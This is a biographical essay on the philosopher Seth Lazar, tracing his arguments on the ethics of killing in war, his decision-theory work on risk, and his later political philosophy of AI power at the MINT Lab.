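# Seth Lazar: a professional biography, from the ethics of war to the MINT Lab

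## How did Seth Lazar come to the ethics of war and to the Australian National University?

Seth Lazar is a moral and political philosopher, now a professor at the School of Government and Policy of Johns Hopkins University in Washington, DC. He made his reputation in the ethics of killing in war and has worked on the philosophy of artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. He was previously at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where he founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab.

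### Education and first posts

Lazar first studied English Language and Literature, at Wadham College, Oxford, from 1999 to 2002, and graduated with a first. He then held a Frank Knox Fellowship at Harvard for a year. In 2004 he returned to Oxford for an MPhil in political theory. The political theorist David Miller supervised his thesis, "A Critical Analysis of Corrective Justice". Corrective justice concerns what people who wrongfully harm others owe their victims.

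For his doctorate, Lazar turned to the closely related question of when one person may harm another at all. He wrote his thesis, "War and Associative Duties", between 2006 and 2009 under Henry Shue, a philosopher known for work on basic rights. The examiners were Jeff McMahan and David Rodin, who had both written books attacking the standard view of killing in war. While still a student, Lazar taught political theory at Pembroke College (2007–09), and he then became a research associate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (2009–11).

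Most of these dates come from one document, the curriculum vitae that the MINT Lab publishes, but other sources confirm parts of it. Johns Hopkins University's staff profile, *Seth Lazar*, lists the same three Oxford degrees, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also dates the doctorate to 2009. The Oxford Martin School's seminar notice, *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2010), lists him as presenting the central idea of his thesis at the institute that November.

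### Walzer, McMahan and the right to life

Just war theory is the branch of ethics concerned with when war is justified and how soldiers may fight it. Modern debate starts from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer argues that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. Soldiers on both sides pose such a threat, so on his view they may kill each other regardless of which side is in the right. Civilians keep their protection because they threaten nobody. Philosophers call the soldiers' equal permission to kill the moral equality of combatants, and they call its defenders traditionalists.

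Revisionists think the doctrine gets ordinary morality wrong. A woman who fights off a murderer does not forfeit her right to life by becoming dangerous to him, and revisionists think the same is true of a soldier who resists an unjust invasion. McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) is the fullest statement of this view. McMahan also makes the practical objection that if soldiers believe they do no wrong so long as they fight by the rules, unscrupulous politicians will always have armies.

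McMahan replaces "posing a threat" with liability. A person is liable to be killed if, through their own conduct, killing them would not violate their right to life. For McMahan, the relevant conduct is being morally responsible for an objectively unjustified threat to someone else. This responsibility comes in degrees. A person is minimally responsible if they are a competent agent who made a voluntary choice that foreseeably contributed to the threat, and most responsible if they are also to blame. Lazar illustrates the difference with a gunsmith who lawfully sells a weapon to a man who later attacks his former boss. Only the attacker is to blame, but the gunsmith is minimally responsible because she chose to sell guns and knew that buyers sometimes misuse them. On McMahan's account, minimal responsibility can be enough for liability.

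That sounds harsh, and McMahan softens it with "narrow proportionality", the principle that the less responsible people are, the less harm others may do them in self-defence, and the more risk a defender should accept to spare them. Much of the argument with Lazar is about this principle.

### The responsibility dilemma

Lazar set out his objection in a long review essay, *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010). He finds McMahan's case against the moral equality of combatants persuasive and does not try to defend Walzer. Instead, he asks what follows from applying McMahan's own theory consistently.

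McMahan wants to hold both that soldiers with a just cause may kill nearly all the soldiers on the unjust side and that hardly any civilians on that side are liable to be killed. Lazar argues that no single threshold of responsibility supports both conclusions.

If only serious responsibility makes a person liable, many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable. Some contribute very little to the threat. Lazar cites S.L.A. Marshall, whose methods other historians have criticised, for the claim that only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so. He also points to the *Nimitz*-class aircraft carrier, which has a crew of over 5,500 for between sixty and eighty aircraft. Other soldiers have excuses. Iraqi conscripts in both Gulf Wars faced the death penalty for desertion. Governments hide the facts about why they fight, and experts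 disagree about the principles, so a nineteen-year-old may believe in a bad cause without much fault.

An opposing soldier cannot tell who has such an excuse, and gunners and pilots aim at coordinates. Anyone who fights will therefore intentionally kill people who are not liable, and if such killing is always impermissible, nobody should fight. Lazar calls this view contingent pacifism, which holds that just wars are possible in theory but that nobody can wage one in practice.

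If the threshold is low, the reluctant conscript and the ship's mechanic are liable, as McMahan needs them to be. But so are a great many civilians, who vote, pay taxes, work in war industries and lend the government legitimacy. Their contributions, like the mechanic's, are small and individually unnecessary. Lazar calls this horn of the dilemma total war.

McMahan offers two arguments for protecting civilians, and Lazar rejects both. The first appeals to narrow proportionality, because civilians bear too little responsibility for death to be a fitting response. Lazar replies that McMahan applies a double standard, challenging soldiers' excuses while accepting those of civilians without scrutiny. He argues that if slight responsibility protects a taxpayer, it should also protect a conscript.

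The second defence is that killing civilians does not help to win wars. Lazar doubts this, citing Robert Pape's finding that seven of thirteen completed suicide-terrorism campaigns between 1980 and 2003 led to significant policy changes by the target state. He also gives an example to show how little the defence protects civilians. A country under attack can either win conventionally and lose 20,000 of its own soldiers and civilians, none of them liable, or strike the aggressor's cities, killing 72,000 adults and 18,000 children and losing nobody. If the adults are liable, their deaths do not count under McMahan's theory, which then favours bombing the cities because 18,000 innocent people would die instead of 20,000.

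So McMahan must give up one of his two results. Lazar also argues more generally that any account of the right to life loose enough to fit the chaos of battle is too loose to be plausible. He suggests that philosophers should perhaps stop looking for a war that violates nobody's rights.

### McMahan's reply

McMahan (2011) answered in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, part of a symposium on his book in *Analysis*. He keeps the middle position and argues that soldiers and civilians differ in more than their degree of responsibility. Almost every soldier who goes armed into a war zone is prepared to kill if necessary, and it is luck that some never fire. By going, they raise the risk that innocent people will die, which makes them liable even if they turn out to harm no one. The mechanics on the carrier enable the planes to fly. An excuse does not remove either group's liability,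 because liability on this account does not require blame.

A civilian's vote, by contrast, almost never changes an outcome. Taxes are compulsory and pay for many good things, so citizens are justified in paying them. McMahan compares the difference in risk to that between ordinary motorists and a driver who intends to run him over. Killing a civilian also usually helps only by terrorising other people into giving in, whereas shooting a soldier removes a threat. McMahan suggests that a person may have to be seriously culpable to be liable to be killed in that way.

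This last point is the best part of McMahan's reply. Lazar's dilemma depends only on how responsible a person is, and McMahan has found a reason for sparing civilians that doesn't depend on responsibility. The reply is less secure on the soldiers who are not liable, since McMahan concedes that there will be some. He asks the reader to suppose that 95 per cent of the soldiers on the unjust side are liable, which is the very proportion Lazar disputes, and treats the deaths of the rest as something close to collateral damage. Lazar had already answered that comparison by arguing that a soldier who aims at a man's head and fires intends to kill him, whatever later emerges about the man. McMahan grants the intention but denies that it breaches the rule against intentionally killing the innocent, because the soldier has made a reasonable mistake about who the target is.

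McMahan did change his mind on one matter, whether a soldier with a just cause who shoots a harmless enemy by reasonable mistake becomes liable to be shot in turn. He used to think so, but now thinks not, because the enemy chose to be in a war zone looking like a threat.

Others also sided with McMahan. In *Walking the Tightrope of Just War*, from the same symposium, Strawser objects that Lazar asks soldiers to know too much. A person attacked by a stranger with a knife doesn't know the stranger's history or state of mind either, but may still fight back. If uncertainty rules out killing in war, it may also rule out ordinary self-defence. This objection is fair against Lazar's more sweeping remarks about what soldiers cannot know, but weaker against his claim that many soldiers are in fact not liable, which would hold even if everyone could tell which soldiers those were.

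### Duties to loved ones

If Lazar is right, anyone who is not a pacifist must explain how war can be justified even though it violates rights. His thesis gives part of an explanation, and he published a developed version in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* in 2013 as *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*. Associative duties are duties owed to particular people, such as family, friends or comrades, because of a relationship with them. Lazar starts by observing that soldiers explain themselves in these terms. In a survey of 568 American infantrymen who had fought in Sicily and North Africa, the men cited solidarity with the group and thoughts of home far more than idealism. Just war theory had mostly ignored such reasons, and Lazar asks whether they have any moral weight.

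Lazar claims that a valuable relationship strengthens a duty in two ways. It increases the duty's stringency, his term for how much a person must sacrifice for the other's sake. A father may have to risk drowning to save his son, for example, but not to save a stranger. It also increases the duty's gravity, or its weight when it conflicts with duties to other people. The second claim is the controversial one, because most philosophers hold that loyalty never justifies seriously harming an innocent outsider.

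The argument for it uses three cases about falling meteors.

1. A meteor will kill five people unless a woman diverts it, in which case it will kill one bystander. Most people think she may divert it. Lazar thinks she should.
2. Two meteors are falling, one towards five strangers and one towards her daughter. She can stop only one, and nobody else is at risk. Lazar thinks she should save her daughter.
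3. One meteor is falling towards her daughter, and diverting it will kill one bystander.

If saving five outweighs not killing one, and saving the daughter outweighs saving five, then saving the daughter outweighs not killing one, so the mother may divert the meteor. Lazar models this with numbers he admits are arbitrary: 1,000 for the reasons against killing the bystander, 1,050 for saving the five, and 1,100 for saving the daughter.

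To extend his argument from a parent to an army, Lazar imagines a village of a hundred families. Raiders attack with innocent captives tied to their horses, and each villager defends his own family at some risk to the captives. Later the village appoints its best fighters to guard everyone. Lazar argues that whatever justified the villagers in fighting should also justify the guards who fight on their behalf, much as a creditor's authority allows a bailiff to collect a debt. He treats armies as guards of the same kind on a larger scale.

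Lazar limits this conclusion. The duty to protect loved ones can outweigh the duty not to kill an innocent person as a side effect, when one life is at stake on each side. It cannot justify killing an innocent person as a means, for example to harvest their organs, or going to war against an enemy who threatens only territory or political institutions. It does apply to some soldiers on the unjust side, who may be justified in defensive operations that protect their comrades and families. Lazar disagrees with most revisionists on this point, though he agrees with them that soldiers need a good reason to fight.

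McMahan objected to the step from the first two cases to the third. His *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”* points out that what a person may do can depend on the alternatives, so two permissions do not always combine to give a third. An example Lazar borrows from the philosopher Frances Kamm shows the problem. A woman may break an appointment to save a drowning child at great risk to herself. She may also go to hit golf balls instead of taking that risk. It does not follow that she may break the appointment to hit golf balls.

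Lazar answers that the costs change from case to case in Kamm's example but stay the same in his meteor cases. He also raises a harder version of the example. A person may let ten strangers die to save her own life, and may kill two people to save ten, yet surely may not kill two to save herself. Perhaps, then, the mother may save her daughter over the five only because she cannot be morally required to make so great a sacrifice, which would not show whether she may kill. Lazar concedes that he cannot fully repair the argument if she is merely *permitted* to save her daughter. It works if she is *required* to, and he believes she is, but he admits he has no conclusive argument for that. The argument therefore depends largely on one intuition about the second case.

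The argument has a further gap, because the meteor kills the bystander as a side effect, while soldiers mostly kill each other on purpose. In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar identifies this as McMahan's central objection, that the article does not explain how duties to loved ones could outweigh the duty not to kill an innocent person intentionally. The article does argue that killing soldiers is less wrong than killing civilians, since soldiers are more likely to be liable, can better defend themselves, and have often chosen the danger. This is a reason to target soldiers rather than civilians if one must fight, but it does not yet show that killing them is a small enough wrong for loyalty to outweigh. Lazar stresses the point he thinks still holds, that if many soldiers killed in ordinary wars are not liable, their deaths can be justified only as a lesser evil. He welcomes McMahan's recent move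 in that direction.

### Posts at the Australian National University

By then Lazar had left Oxford. He joined the ANU's School of Philosophy as a research fellow in 2011, and in the same year won the American Philosophical Association's Frank Chapman Sharp prize for the best unpublished monograph on the philosophy of war and peace. He also continued his argument with McMahan, guest-editing a symposium on *Killing in War* for the journal *Ethics* in 2011 and organising a public lecture by McMahan at the ANU in 2014.

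In 2013 the Australian Research Council gave him a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award, worth A$366,000, for the project "Justifying War", which ran to 2015. The acknowledgements of the associative-duties article confirm the award. He became a senior research fellow in 2015. The author's note to Lazar (2017), an essay on Walzer and his critics in *Daedalus*, still lists him as a senior research fellow and mentions *Sparing Civilians*, his book on why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. According to the MINT Lab's curriculum vitae, he was associate professor and head of the School of Philosophy from 2017 to 2019, and became a full professor in 2020.

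## What did Sparing Civilians argue, and how did it lead to work on risk?

In his article on associative duties, Lazar had briefly listed some reasons why killing soldiers is less wrong than killing civilians. He made the full case in his first book, *Sparing Civilians* (2015). There he argues against political and military leaders who want to loosen the protection of civilians, and against philosophers who have concluded that this protection is little more than a convenient fiction. Lazar's curriculum vitae dates the book to 2016, but the Portobello Bookshop's page says the Oxford University Press hardback was published on 5 November 2015.

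### The thesis

Lazar calls his thesis Moral Distinction: "In war, with rare exceptions, killing noncombatants is worse than killing combatants." Frowe (2018) quotes it in *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians*, the introduction to a set of papers in the journal *Law and Philosophy*. By "worse" Lazar means that the moral reasons against the act are stronger, given all the facts. The comparison also assumes that the number of people affected, the degree of harm and the killer's aim are the same in both cases, as Tadros (2018) explains in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*.

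Lazar agrees with McMahan that liability matters most in justifying a killing, but he thinks it cannot support this thesis. Soldiers fighting for an unjust cause face opponents, both soldiers and civilians, who have done nothing to lose their right to life, so liability gives them no reason to prefer one target to another. For soldiers on the just side, the responsibility dilemma returns, because many enemy civilians are as responsible for the war as many enemy soldiers. Lazar therefore adopts a demanding standard of liability, which almost no civilians and only some soldiers meet. By this standard, most killing in war violates someone's rights, so he has to explain why some violations are worse than others.

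Henry Shue, Lazar's doctoral supervisor, had complained that revisionists could only tell soldiers on the wrong side of a war to stop fighting. Lazar thinks they should stop, but he can also tell them that killing civilians is a more serious wrong than killing soldiers.

### Necessity and opportunism

The book's first argument is that needless killing is worse than killing that serves a purpose, and that killing civilians seldom helps to win a war. Tramel (2017), reviewing the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, cites Lazar's example of the Allied bombing of German cities, which failed to turn the population against its government. But terror sometimes works, as in the Second Boer War, when the British persuaded guerrillas to give up by making their families suffer while the men were away fighting. Lazar concedes that necessity "protects civilians least when they need it most".

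His second argument, which doesn't depend on whether terror works, contrasts two ways of killing. An opportunistic killer uses the victim to gain something they couldn't have gained without the victim. An eliminative killer removes an obstacle or threat, and would have been just as well off had the victim never been there. Benbaji (2018), in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, illustrates the difference with a sniper. If a civilian walks into the line of fire and the sniper shoots him to hit an enemy soldier behind him, the killing is eliminative. If the soldier is hiding in a cave and the sniper shoots the civilian to lure the soldier out, the killing is opportunistic.

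Lazar holds that opportunistic killing is worse than eliminative killing. He suggests that someone might permissibly kill one innocent person eliminatively to save perhaps four lives besides their own, but would have to save many more to justify killing opportunistically. An army attacking a hill would prefer to find it empty, but one that bombs a city to frighten a government kills opportunistically, because its plan depends on people living there.

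However, some killings of civilians are eliminative, such as killing a human shield or killing a civilian to cut the enemy's productive capacity. Killing soldiers can also be opportunistic, since armies do it partly to demoralise the survivors. Lazar answers that most killings in war are both eliminative and opportunistic, but that killings of civilians are more opportunistic than killings of soldiers.

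That answer drew heavy criticism. Walen (2018), in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Noncombatants*, argues that talk of mixtures makes sense only as a claim about the killer's motives, and that motives matter too little to support the answer. He imagines a woman who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one in order to save the five, but who also hates the one and is glad to see him die. Walen thinks she does nothing impermissible. Even if hatred were her only motive, he thinks she would commit at most a minor wrong, nothing like murder, so long as she would never have acted unless a justification was available.

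In *Sparing Civilians*, a review for the *Philosophical Review*, Parry (2020) asks how anyone could measure how opportunistic a killing is. According to Parry, Lazar concedes in his reply to the symposium that he owes a fuller account, and offers some suggestions but admits that the issue remains vexed. The concession is serious because, without the idea of mixtures, the second argument covers only clear cases such as terror bombing.

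### Risky killing

The book's most original argument is that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, given what the killer could know at the time, that the victim was innocent. "Innocent" here means only "not liable to be killed". Civilians are more likely than soldiers to be innocent, so someone who kills an innocent civilian usually takes a greater moral risk, and does a more serious wrong, than someone who kills an innocent soldier. Lazar (2015) also published a version of this argument in *Ethics* as "Risky Killing and the Ethics of War".

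This example is adapted from two cases in Lazar's *Risky Killing* (2017), a companion paper. A sniper is shooting into a crowd. In separate incidents, two demolition workers are each about to blow up a building when they see a man on it. The first has heard on the radio that the shots are coming from her building, and through a telescope she sees what looks like a rifle. She puts the probability that the man is innocent at 0.01. The second has no telescope, can barely see the man, and has heard nothing about where the shots are coming from. She puts the probability at 0.8. Both women blow up their buildings, and both men turn out to have been holding cameras.

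On the usual view, the two killings are equally bad in light of all the facts, though the second woman may be more to blame. Lazar thinks the second killing is itself worse. He offers a scale, which he calls artificial, on which killing an innocent person counts as 100 if the killer was certain the victim was innocent and 50 if the killer was certain the victim was liable. If the scale rises in a straight line between those points, the first killing counts as 50.5 and the second as 90. Lazar suspects that the curve gets steeper, so raising the killer's confidence that the victim is innocent from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more wrong than raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

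One of his two reasons for this view is disrespect. He explains it with a simpler case, in which a worker demolishes a building for profit without knowing whether anyone is inside. If she goes ahead when the chance of killing someone is 0.8, she treats avoiding that death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit. If the chance is 0.01, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit.

The other reason is security, which Lazar explains with the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that some goods must persist even if circumstances change. For example, someone who would leave you if you lost your money isn't really your friend. Similarly, Lazar argues that people are secure only if others would avoid wrongfully harming them across a range of situations. Someone willing to kill a person who has a 0.8 probability of being innocent would also kill at any lower probability, so the victim's survival depends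 more on luck.

Lazar argues that how wrong a killing is can differ from how much the killer is to blame. He is replying to the obvious objection that his argument shows only the killer's degree of blame. If someone secretly drugs the worker and makes her reckless, the worker does the graver wrong but is probably blameless. If she goes ahead believing that a building is probably occupied, and it turns out to be empty, she is to blame but has wronged nobody.

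Tadros accepts part of the principle. He agrees that the probability of the victim's innocence affects how wrong an intentional killing is, but denies that the probability of success does. In his view, a murderer who was trying to hit his victim can't plead that he is a poor shot. Lazar disagrees. He thinks a killer who loads 999 bullets into a 1,000-chamber revolver and spins the cylinder wrongs the victim more than one who loads a single bullet. Moral Distinction doesn't depend on Lazar being right about this, because it needs only the claim about innocence, which Tadros accepts.

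Tadros also doubts that the argument helps with killings by the unjust side, since neither the soldiers nor the civilians it attacks are liable. Lazar could reply that the 2017 paper counts the killer's own sincere and sane estimate of whether the target is liable, and a deceived soldier may honestly believe that his enemies are. But this has the awkward result that effective propaganda makes a soldier's killings less wrong.

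Parry's objection is harder to meet. Two attackers are about to shoot two innocent people. On the attackers' evidence, the first victim is 80 per cent likely to be liable and the second 20 per cent. A bystander knows that both are innocent and can save only one. Lazar's principle implies that she should save the second, since that killing would be the more serious wrong, yet it seems fairer to toss a coin. Lazar could say that the principle affects only the killer's reasons, but then it would give outsiders, including lawmakers, no reason to steer soldiers away from civilians. That reply would also fit poorly with his explanation, which bases the extra wrong on what the killer does to the victim, since a rescuer would surely have reason to prevent that.

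### Vulnerability, defencelessness and the role of soldiers

Lazar also argues that killing people is worse when they are vulnerable and defenceless, and that civilians are usually more vulnerable and defenceless than soldiers. He measures vulnerability by the harm a person can expect from a threat. Defenceless people cannot protect themselves and must depend on what others choose to do. Soldiers can be in this position too, as in Walzer's example of a soldier caught taking a bath. Lazar replies that although everyone has a duty not to harm the vulnerable, the further duty to protect them is much stronger towards civilians than towards enemy soldiers.

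But measuring vulnerability by expected harm can favour the wrong policy. Benbaji adapts an example from Tadros in which a bomber will kill 1,000 people whether the target is a city of a million civilians or a group of 10,000 soldiers. Each civilian would run a risk of one in a thousand and each soldier a risk of one in ten, so bombing the city looks better when judged by the risk to each person. Tadros also doubts that defencelessness is bad in itself. He describes two devoted friends on a desert island, either of whom could kill the other at any time, and sees nothing to regret in their situation.

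In the last argument, Lazar holds that soldiers weaken their own claim not to be killed by acting recklessly and by choosing a dangerous role, often to draw fire away from civilians. In effect, a soldier asks an enemy who is going to kill someone wrongfully to kill him instead of a civilian. Tadros doubts that soldiers with a just cause would agree to this, since Allied soldiers in the Second World War wanted to protect civilians by winning, which they could not do if they were killed.

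Lazar does not present any of these arguments as decisive. Some are meant to apply where others fail, so that almost every case has at least one strong reason for sparing civilians and most have several. Killing human shields, for example, may be both necessary and eliminative, but the shields are still defenceless and probably innocent.

### Objections to the thesis as a whole

Tramel's review is mostly praise. His one complaint is that Lazar could say more clearly that the thesis does not cover ordinary crime, since a robber who kills for money does the same wrong whether or not the victim is a soldier. Tadros raises a more troubling case, that of the people who ran Nazi concentration camps. Many were neither members of the armed forces nor taking part in hostilities, so they count as noncombatants. Yet killing one of them to save innocent lives seems, if anything, better than killing a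 German soldier.

In a symposium paper that Frowe summarises, Cheyney Ryan argues that citizens who knowingly sustain a war authorise it. He says most American soldiers in the Vietnam War had little choice about fighting, while the public had complete choice about supporting it. He compares citizens to Mafia bosses who order a turf war, and thinks harming them to make them call it off doesn't exploit them. The comparison fits a few leaders better than a whole population, which includes children and people who opposed the war.

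Tadros's main objection is that the thesis is often false for the unjust side. When Nazi soldiers killed Allied soldiers, they prolonged the war and helped the Holocaust continue, whereas killing Allied civilians probably did little to advance their cause. Tadros proposes a narrower principle, that for those with just aims, intentionally killing civilians is harder to *justify* than intentionally killing soldiers.

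As Tadros points out, the argument from necessity also relies on such further effects, so Lazar cannot consistently exclude them by holding them fixed in his comparison. In his reply, Lazar repeats Shue's complaint that revisionists offer unjust soldiers no guidance. This counts against the narrower principle but doesn't show that the broader one is true.

Benbaji turns the responsibility dilemma against Lazar. A bomber can save 1,000 innocent people by killing either 600 enemy soldiers, each 50 per cent likely to be liable, or 400 enemy civilians, each 25 per cent likely. Either raid will kill about 300 innocent people. Benbaji argues that if the bomber may kill the soldiers, it is hard to see why she may not kill the smaller number of civilians. If she may kill neither group, the result is close to pacifism.

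Lazar's scale does separate the two raids. The expected wrong is 22,500 for the soldiers (600 × 0.5 × 75) and 26,250 for the civilians (400 × 0.75 × 87.5). A steeper curve would widen the gap, and Lazar defends one at length in *Strengthening moral distinction* (2018), his reply to the symposium. But Benbaji wants to explain a legal rule that forbids targeting civilians however many soldiers' lives it would save. No finite gap can explain that rule, because killing the civilians would come out better if it saved enough soldiers.

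### From war to decisions under uncertainty

By the time the symposium appeared, Lazar was writing and editing reference works on the ethics of war. He wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "War" (2016) and edited *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of War* (2018) with Frowe. His own research had moved towards a more general problem.

Many philosophers who believe in rights hold that intentionally killing an innocent person is permissible only to avert a rare catastrophe. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith had pointed out that if such a killing is so terrible, it is hard to justify running even a small risk of committing one to save a single life. In war, the problem grows with the number of people killed.

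Lazar thinks his principle helps, because a killing based on strong evidence of liability is a lesser wrong even if the evidence turns out to be misleading. In the 2017 paper he imagines someone who can achieve her aim by killing either of two people, whose probabilities of innocence are 0.5 and 0.9. On his scale, killing the first person counts as 75 if that person is innocent, and killing the second counts as 95. The expected wrong is therefore 37.5 for the first (0.5 × 75) and 85.5 for the second (0.9 × 95). If every killing of an innocent person counted as 100, the figures would be 50 and 90. An aim worth 40 would justify killing the first person on Lazar's scale, but would justify killing neither if every such killing counted as 100.

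The same question arises wherever people who care about rights must act without knowing all the facts. In 2016 the Australian Research Council awarded A$335,000 to "Ethics and Risk", a project that Lazar led. The other investigators were Lara Buchak at Berkeley and Katie Steele, Alan Hájek, Jackson and Pettit at the ANU. Jackson had helped pose the problem, and Pettit had supplied the idea behind the argument from security.

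Lazar called the larger subject deontological decision theory, an account of how someone who thinks rights and duties matter, as well as good outcomes, should act when the facts are uncertain. Standard decision theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and recommends the act with the highest total. Someone who believes in rights could try to keep this method by assigning large negative values to rights violations.

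Lazar thinks that is not enough. "Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centred Options" (*Ethics*, 2017) claims, as he explains in a note to *Risky Killing*, that choosing the act with the highest expected value is at most sufficient for acting permissibly, and is not necessary. Agent-centred options are permissions to do less than the best when the best would require too great a sacrifice from the agent. Suppose a man may refuse to give up his leg to save a stranger even when the rescue is certain to succeed. It would be odd if he lost that permission once the rescue became merely probable, but a strict duty to maximise expected value could take it away. Such permissions had already been a problem for Lazar's meteor cases.

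He guest-edited a symposium on ethics and decision theory for *Ethics* in 2017 and published further papers on the subject over the next few years. According to a biographical note from IFDT, a philosophy institute in Belgrade, he was also writing a book provisionally called "Duty Under Doubt". His CV lists no book by that name, but it does list a 2020 article, "Duty and Doubt", in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*.

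## How did he turn to AI, and what has the MINT Lab done?

When "Duty and Doubt" appeared in 2020, Lazar was already running Humanising Machine Intelligence, a project on the morality, law and politics of data and AI. It had A$5.5 million from the ANU's Grand Challenge programme. According to his curriculum vitae, Lazar was its founding lead and ran it from 2018 to 2021. His nine colleagues included the philosophers Colin Klein and Katie Steele (Steele had also joined "Ethics and Risk"), as well as computer scientists, a sociologist, a lawyer and specialists in international relations.

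Some of this was already familiar to him, and in 2019 he organised a workshop on decision theory and AI. He also seems to have been somewhat sceptical at first, since he called a 2018 talk at the ANU "Machine Ethics: A Solution in Search of a Problem".

His interest then moved towards power. In a 2024 interview for the podcast Generally Intelligent, excerpted in Imbue's *Seth Lazar, Australian National University*, he says he came to see machine learning as the most significant boost to the capabilities of powerful people since the invention of law. His example is software that records and summarises Zoom meetings, because whoever gets the summaries can use them to shape how people behave. This explains why he took up the *political* philosophy of AI, but not what first drew him to AI. The MINT Lab's page on his interview with another podcast, The Gradient, begins with a warning that people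 who think they are reasoning a priori may only be generalising from the technology they know.

### The lab and its money

Lazar stepped down from Humanising Machine Intelligence to take up a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council, worth A$1,020,698. His project, "Automatic Authorities: Charting a Course for Legitimate AI", aimed to develop new theories of power and its justification, and apply them to states and others who use AI to exercise power. The fellowship began in April 2022, the same month he launched the MINT Lab at the ANU with a public lecture by Jamie Susskind, a barrister who writes about technology and politics.

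In early 2026 the MINT Lab's website listed 23 people, 14 of them doctoral or visiting students. Daniel Kilov, who works in philosophy and cognitive science, manages the lab, and Secil Yanik Guyot is its research engineer. Most of the others are philosophers, but there are also computer scientists, lawyers and a linguist. Another 34 people are affiliates.

Besides the fellowship and the ANU's own money, the curriculum vitae lists these grants for work on AI:

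| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | US$234,000 | Whether leaving moral decisions to machines erodes people's moral skill |
| 2022 | Australian Research Council, with Insurance Australia Group (IAG) and the ANU | A$495,000, with A$350,000 from IAG and A$100,000 from the ANU | How AI can serve the social function of insurance without discrimination, loss of privacy or unaccountable power |
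| 2022 | Google | US$10,000 | The social impact of language models |
| 2023 | AI2050 | US$50,000 | Building up the "normative philosophy of computing" as a field |
| 2024 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | US$999,886 | Anticipating and steering the effects of AI agents on society |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing | US$480,000 | Unrestricted support for sociotechnical AI safety, which studies AI models together with the people and institutions around them |
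| 2024 | OpenAI | US$50,000 | A "moral conscience" for AI agents |
| 2024 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | US$500,000 | Tools for sociotechnical AI safety |

The 2024 grants total just over US$2 million. Lazar deferred the last of them until he arrived at Johns Hopkins, where the lab is now based.

### Power in the Algorithmic City

Lazar developed the main argument of his later ANU years in the Tanner Lectures on AI and Human Values, which he gave at Stanford in January 2023. He had given an earlier version as the Kamm Lecture at Harvard in 2022. The first Tanner Lecture became an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2025, and the second was about how platforms distribute attention. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, the sociologist Marion Fourcade responded to the first lecture and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to the second. Joshua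 Cohen and Renée Jorgensen joined a discussion of both on the third day.

In the preprint of that article, *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) starts from the fact that software now mediates much of what people do together. Social media, search engines, online markets, email filters and chatbots all carry communication between people, and many change it on the way. He calls these systems algorithmic intermediaries, and the network of relationships that run through them the Algorithmic City. A program that helps a judge decide on bail is not part of the Algorithmic City, because it only informs the judge and doesn't connect anyone.

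Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. Law mostly does this from outside, by setting limits and punishing people who cross them, while an intermediary does it from inside, by deciding which actions are possible. In Meta's Horizons virtual world, for example, users can't grope one another's avatars because the software keeps the avatars apart.

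Human go-betweens have always had some of this power. Iago has it in *Othello*, but only over a handful of people. Languages and legal systems shape millions of lives, but nobody can rewrite them quickly. The people who run a large platform have both reach and control. Mark Zuckerberg could change what a vast number of people saw by deciding to change Facebook's News Feed.

Lazar doesn't want to abolish this power, because people won't give up the services and somebody has to stop users from preying on one another. But he doesn't think good results are enough to justify it. He asks what the powerful use their power for, how they use it, and who has the authority to use it. These questions rest on three values: freedom from wrongful interference and the risk of it, equality between people, and a community's control over the terms on which its members live together.

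Even when a ruler happens to do the right thing, his subjects are at risk if nothing stops him from doing otherwise, so the "how" test requires rules they can hold him to. He may pass that test too and still lack authority. Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Lazar thinks that the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it has no authority to govern because Facebook set it up unilaterally. In his view, only the people subject to a power can give it authority over them, through democratic procedures.

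The same tests apply to companies that "align" their language models with human values. Training a model to refuse certain requests takes options away from its users, so Lazar counts it as a way of governing them. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its model Claude combined principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The constitution did not rank these principles, so most of the interpreting was left to the model. At best, he argues, such training improves what the power is used for but does not settle the questions of procedure and authority.

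Political philosophers usually understand authority as a right to make laws and to coerce people who break them. Lazar challenges this with an imaginary place called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives online and the software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody can steal or send a banned message, so there is nothing to obey and nobody to coerce. But we can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is forbidden. Lazar concludes that authority is fundamentally a right to *govern*, and that the corresponding duty is not to resist or interfere. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword, who had earlier imagined a similar society, holds that legal authority would be redundant there. Lazar agrees, but replies that legal authority is only one kind of authority.

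Pre-Emptopolis also describes what people could lose. Law has to be public because people couldn't otherwise follow it, and people can break it in protest. Lazar calls these features accidental virtues and compares them with the fairness of insurance. While no one can tell who will be unlucky, the lucky have to subsidise the unlucky. Once genetic tests can tell them apart, the subsidy disappears unless someone deliberately restores it. Platforms can enforce rules without making them public, so publicity and room for protest will likewise survive only if someone builds them in.

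One could object that all this is out of proportion, since a state can imprison people or send them to war, while a platform can suspend an account. Lazar accepts that the standards should vary with the stakes, but he answers that small effects add up across billions of users, and that the indirect effects can be terrible, as when a platform's amplification helps to incite genocide. He adds that governing needs more justification than mere influence, so software that enforces a norm by blocking copyright infringement needs more than an advertisement that only tries to sell something.

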